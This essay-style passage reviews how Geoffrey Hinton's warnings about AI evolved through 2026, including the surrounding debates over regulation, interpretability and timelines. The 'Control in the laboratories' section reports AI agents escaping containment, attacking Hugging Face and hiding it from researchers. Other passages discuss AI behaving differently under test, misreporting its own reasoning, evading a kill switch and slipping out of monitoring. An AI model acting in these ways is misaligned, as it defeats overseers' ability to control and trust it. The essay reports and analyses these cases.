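Hinton has misjudged the pace of AI in both directions. He told Pelley that neural networks took "much, much longer than I expected" to work well. AI then advanced so fast that he abandoned his view that machines smarter than people were decades away. This record is a reason to take his predictions about where the technology is heading more seriously than his predictions about when it will get there.

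Hinton's mistaken 2016 prediction about radiologists is a much weaker reason to reject the "No" than to doubt his forecasts, because the "No" doesn't forecast anything. If the "No" means that humanity can't foresee what AI will do, the mistake if anything supports it. One of the people who knew most about neural networks was wrong about their effect on a single profession, even though he thought it was obvious.

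## What Hinton has said since, and how the answer holds in 2026

Hinton's warnings have become more specific since the broadcast. In 2023 he told Pelley that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety, and he named no deadline for finding one. By the autumn of 2026 he wanted a particular kind of regulator and was giving politicians a year or two to create it.

### A guess and a hope

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that there was a 10% to 20% risk of AI eventually taking control from people, but he called the figure a wild guess. The written summary, CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, leaves out that caveat, much as reporters in 2023 had left out his "may". It quotes him as saying that "people haven't understood what's coming", which sounds like his answer to Pelley but leaves open the possibility that somebody has understood.

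Three months later, Hinton had returned to his earlier view. "Nobody even knows how to think about what's gonna happen," he says in the transcript of the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He also saw no chance of stopping AI, because it has too many good uses and no country would open its servers to foreign inspectors. He didn't think anyone could build an AI smarter than people but unable to wipe them out. His only remaining hope was an AI that could get rid of people but wouldn't want to.

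Hinton compares making such an AI to bringing up a child. Programmers can change ordinary software by editing a few lines, but the makers of a neural network have only indirect control, as parents do. Rewards and punishments help, he says, and good examples help more. Developers instead train chatbots on everything they can find on the web, "including the diaries of serial killers". He thinks better examples would help a lot, but admits that nobody knows how to make such an AI reliably benevolent.

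The comparison makes the developers look better placed than they are, because a child is born with a capacity for affection that parents didn't have to invent. It would also be hard to check a system's motives, since one that wants people to flourish would look the same from outside as one that only acts as if it does. His hope therefore depends on people learning to see what goes on inside these systems.

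By September 2026 Hinton had added that greater intelligence might sometimes help. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports an example Hinton gave *The Atlantic* of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people. A really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But a system could know what people meant without caring about it, and Hinton said that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they are given. He thought that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control simply because that is the way to get things done.

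### A year left for Congress

Hinton briefed US senators in private on 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as the other speakers. Cotra had investigated a July 2026 attack in which AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) targeted Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hinton told reporters after the briefing that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. On a 6 October podcast, he put the time left at one or two years, according to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

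Hinton proposes treating powerful AI like a new medicine. A drug company has to collect evidence that a drug is safe and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling it, and Hinton wants AI developers to face independent evaluators in the same way. He told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

The FDA comparison is a sensible response to ignorance, since regulators can approve a drug without knowing exactly how it works. But unlike a drug, an AI system that can recognise a test might behave differently during it, and passing would then prove much less.

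The briefing left Hinton slightly more hopeful about politicians, though he pointed out that the senators who came were the ones already worried. He was right to be careful, as Everett and Gold reported later that month in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. In the week of the briefing, a Republican's objection had blocked another senator's attempt to rush through a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Hinton told CNN that such a "kill switch" wouldn't work in the long run (The News International, *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI*, 2026). He had explained on One Decision that a system cleverer than people could talk the person at the switch out of using it, or interfere with the mechanism.

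### Ng and Huang disagree

On 27 September, *CBS Sunday Morning* put the question more bluntly than Pelley had, in the CBS News video *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* Correspondent David Pogue interviewed Hinton and others, then asked Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, whether to take the recent declarations of a threat to humanity seriously. CBS News' *AI risks*, the video's summary, distinguishes Ng from the experts who discussed the dangers.

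Ng has long thought the fear of extinction is overblown. In October 2023, the month of the *60 Minutes* interview, he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were encouraging this fear to avoid competing with open-source software. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His reply answers the charge of a commercial motive for himself, but not for the companies.

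Ng made a better argument in his newsletter, *The Batch*, the same year. He wrote that people have plenty of experience controlling things more powerful than any individual, such as corporations and states, and that they make good use of things they can't control completely, such as aeroplanes in turbulence. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a guarantee of safety. It is a weaker reply to Hinton's fear of a mistake that people can't correct, because people made aviation safe by learning from crashes that didn't threaten humanity as a whole.

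In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, Jensen Huang of Nvidia was harsher, calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. A few days later he told a *New York Times* podcast that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

"All" is plainly false, since Hinton bet his career on neural networks and was right, though he was wrong about radiologists. Huang has a better case when he says that the 10% to 20% figure isn't grounded in science. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and Hinton himself had called the number a guess.

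Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works only if the 10% is roughly right. People board buses every day that have some small chance of crashing, so a critic who puts the risk of takeover at one in a million can agree with Hinton about the bus and still not consider takeover a serious risk. A passenger can also choose to wait for the next bus, but no single person or country can decide for everyone to delay AI.

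Constantin also describes the 10% to 20% as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. CBS had described it as the chance that AI takes control, which people might survive.

Huang and Hinton are closer on the practical question than they sound. Huang said in the same podcast that companies shouldn't release AI systems they can't control. Hinton would agree, but he wouldn't let the companies decide whether they have control. On the day of his *Guardian* interview, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack and to record containment failures.

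### "Chernobyl"

Three weeks after saying that he wasn't predicting anything specific, Hinton made a specific prediction in a *Guardian* interview published on 3 November: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he had in mind an AI-powered attack on energy supplies that cuts off the power or brings down the financial system for a long time, not necessarily a nuclear accident. He said that people could recover from it and that it might make world leaders pay attention.

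The warning reappeared in the headline of a Channel 4 News article on 20 November, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). Hinton told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it but weren't trying nearly hard enough. He also thought AI systems were close to being able to develop their own successors without human help.

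Hinton's prediction of a Chernobyl is easy to check because it expires at the end of 2027. It also fits awkwardly with what he told Pelley about having to get AI right the first time, since people who survive a disaster and learn from it get another try. If he is right about the blackout, at least some serious mistakes with AI will be recoverable.

### What changed after 2023

Hinton's view of AI development as a whole has changed the most. Pelley reported in 2023 that Hinton had no regrets. In November 2026, Hinton suggested to the *Guardian* that humanity might have "been better off never developing it". The two views are compatible, but the second is much gloomier. Kennedy also places Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI down, whereas in 2025 Hinton had dwelt on why it couldn't be stopped.

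Much else is the same. He still expects great benefits in medicine, describes takeover as a risk and not a certainty, and told the *Guardian* that he isn't a "doomer". Above all, he still says that nobody knows how to make sure AI won't want to harm people. In 2023 he said it would be great if we could do that, and by 2025 he was calling it the only hope.

### Looking inside the networks

If Hinton's "No" means that people don't understand how trained networks work inside, it is less true than it was. Some of the best evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, by building a simplified stand-in from parts that respond to recognisable concepts. They traced which parts influenced which on a given prompt, then checked the result by suppressing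 or boosting the same concepts in the real model.

Some of the explanations are detailed. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the total while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it often picks the rhyme before it starts the second line. The researchers could suppress the planned word and get a line with a different ending.

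But the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. The addition example also gives a reason not to rely on the model to explain the rest, since its account of its own arithmetic was wrong.

Samuel Hammond was right in 2023 that researchers can measure everything inside an artificial network, but the hard part has always been working out what the measurements mean. Two years later, this was still slow even for a single sum. Hinton's longer answer to Pelley, that people have a good idea of roughly what a network is doing but not of the details, describes the results better than his "No" does.

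Researchers also have a second, easier source of information, the reasoning that many systems write out in English before they answer. Hinton worried on One Decision that AI systems might develop their own language for thinking, leaving people with no idea what they were thinking. There is some sign of a move in the wrong direction, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much harder to monitor than earlier models, according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

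Hinton said in 2023 that people did understand one thing, the learning algorithm, because they had designed it, but that may not remain true. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that AI now writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Writing code to a researcher's instructions is different from devising the method, but the companies want to automate the research too. Kokotajlo expects that people would then rely on explanations written by AI to follow what was happening.

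### Control in the laboratories

On the safety reading, Hinton's "No" means that people have no method that guarantees AI stays under control. The evidence for that claim is much stronger than it was in 2023, when Hinton could point only to the lack of a guarantee, because failures had occurred by the end of 2026.

The best-known incident is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told a group of agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hundreds of them, or about a thousand by Kokotajlo's count, broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked the site together. Hinton stressed that they had also conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers. Ma reports that in September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. In May, other agents had taken over a German website and used it to post messages to one another.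 Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without making it public.

Staff at AI companies are worried too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that companies were releasing models they admitted they might not be able to control. A week later, warnings by Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity alarmed members of Congress, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

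Some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

None of this amounts to a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had set them, and people found out and could respond. Ng could fairly describe this as people learning to control a technology. But sceptics can no longer dismiss AI systems escaping and deceiving their makers as science fiction, as they could in 2023.

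### Forecasts twenty years apart

If Hinton's "No" meant that people cannot foresee what building AI will lead to, the disagreement among forecasters is evidence for it. Kokotajlo gives about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated all AI research by the end of 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

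A panel of experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, expected a longer wait still. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

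The forecasters were answering different questions, which explains some of the gap, and the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the events of the summer. But if Kokotajlo is right about automated research, the other milestones should follow fairly quickly, so the forecasters do disagree. A government planning for AI would not know from their forecasts whether it had two years or twenty to prepare.

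Hinton's deadline of a year or two can be consistent with his view that nobody knows what will happen. Someone who thinks a flood might come in two years or in twenty should start building a flood wall now.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more trust in institutions. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. So they urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, neither of which requires accurate predictions. Their argument is the best reply to the foresight reading, because people who can't see what is coming can still prepare for several possibilities. But it depends on institutions acting in time, and the stalled Senate talks suggest they may not.

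### The five-year forecast

Hinton gave Pelley one forecast with a date, that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". The five years end in October 2028. The words "may well" make the forecast hard to prove wrong, but it would look implausible now if AI had stalled, as some critics in 2023 expected.

In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a computer science problem that had been open for decades. They showed how to find the links that connect a network with the lowest total weight, in time proportional to the network's size and without using randomness. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their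 own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

AI has also begun to outdo people at parts of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. In mathematics and in work of this kind, Hinton's forecast has come true about two years early.

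Whether Hinton's prediction has come true in general depends on what he meant by reasoning. His own experience is mixed. According to 虎嗅网, he gave GPT an algorithm he had thought of 30 years earlier, and within minutes it designed an experiment, ran it and reported the results. This would once have taken him a week. But he still drew on his decades of research to choose the problem and decide what the results meant.

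AI does worst where answers are hard to check, and that includes research on its own safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the network algorithm, scored below chance.
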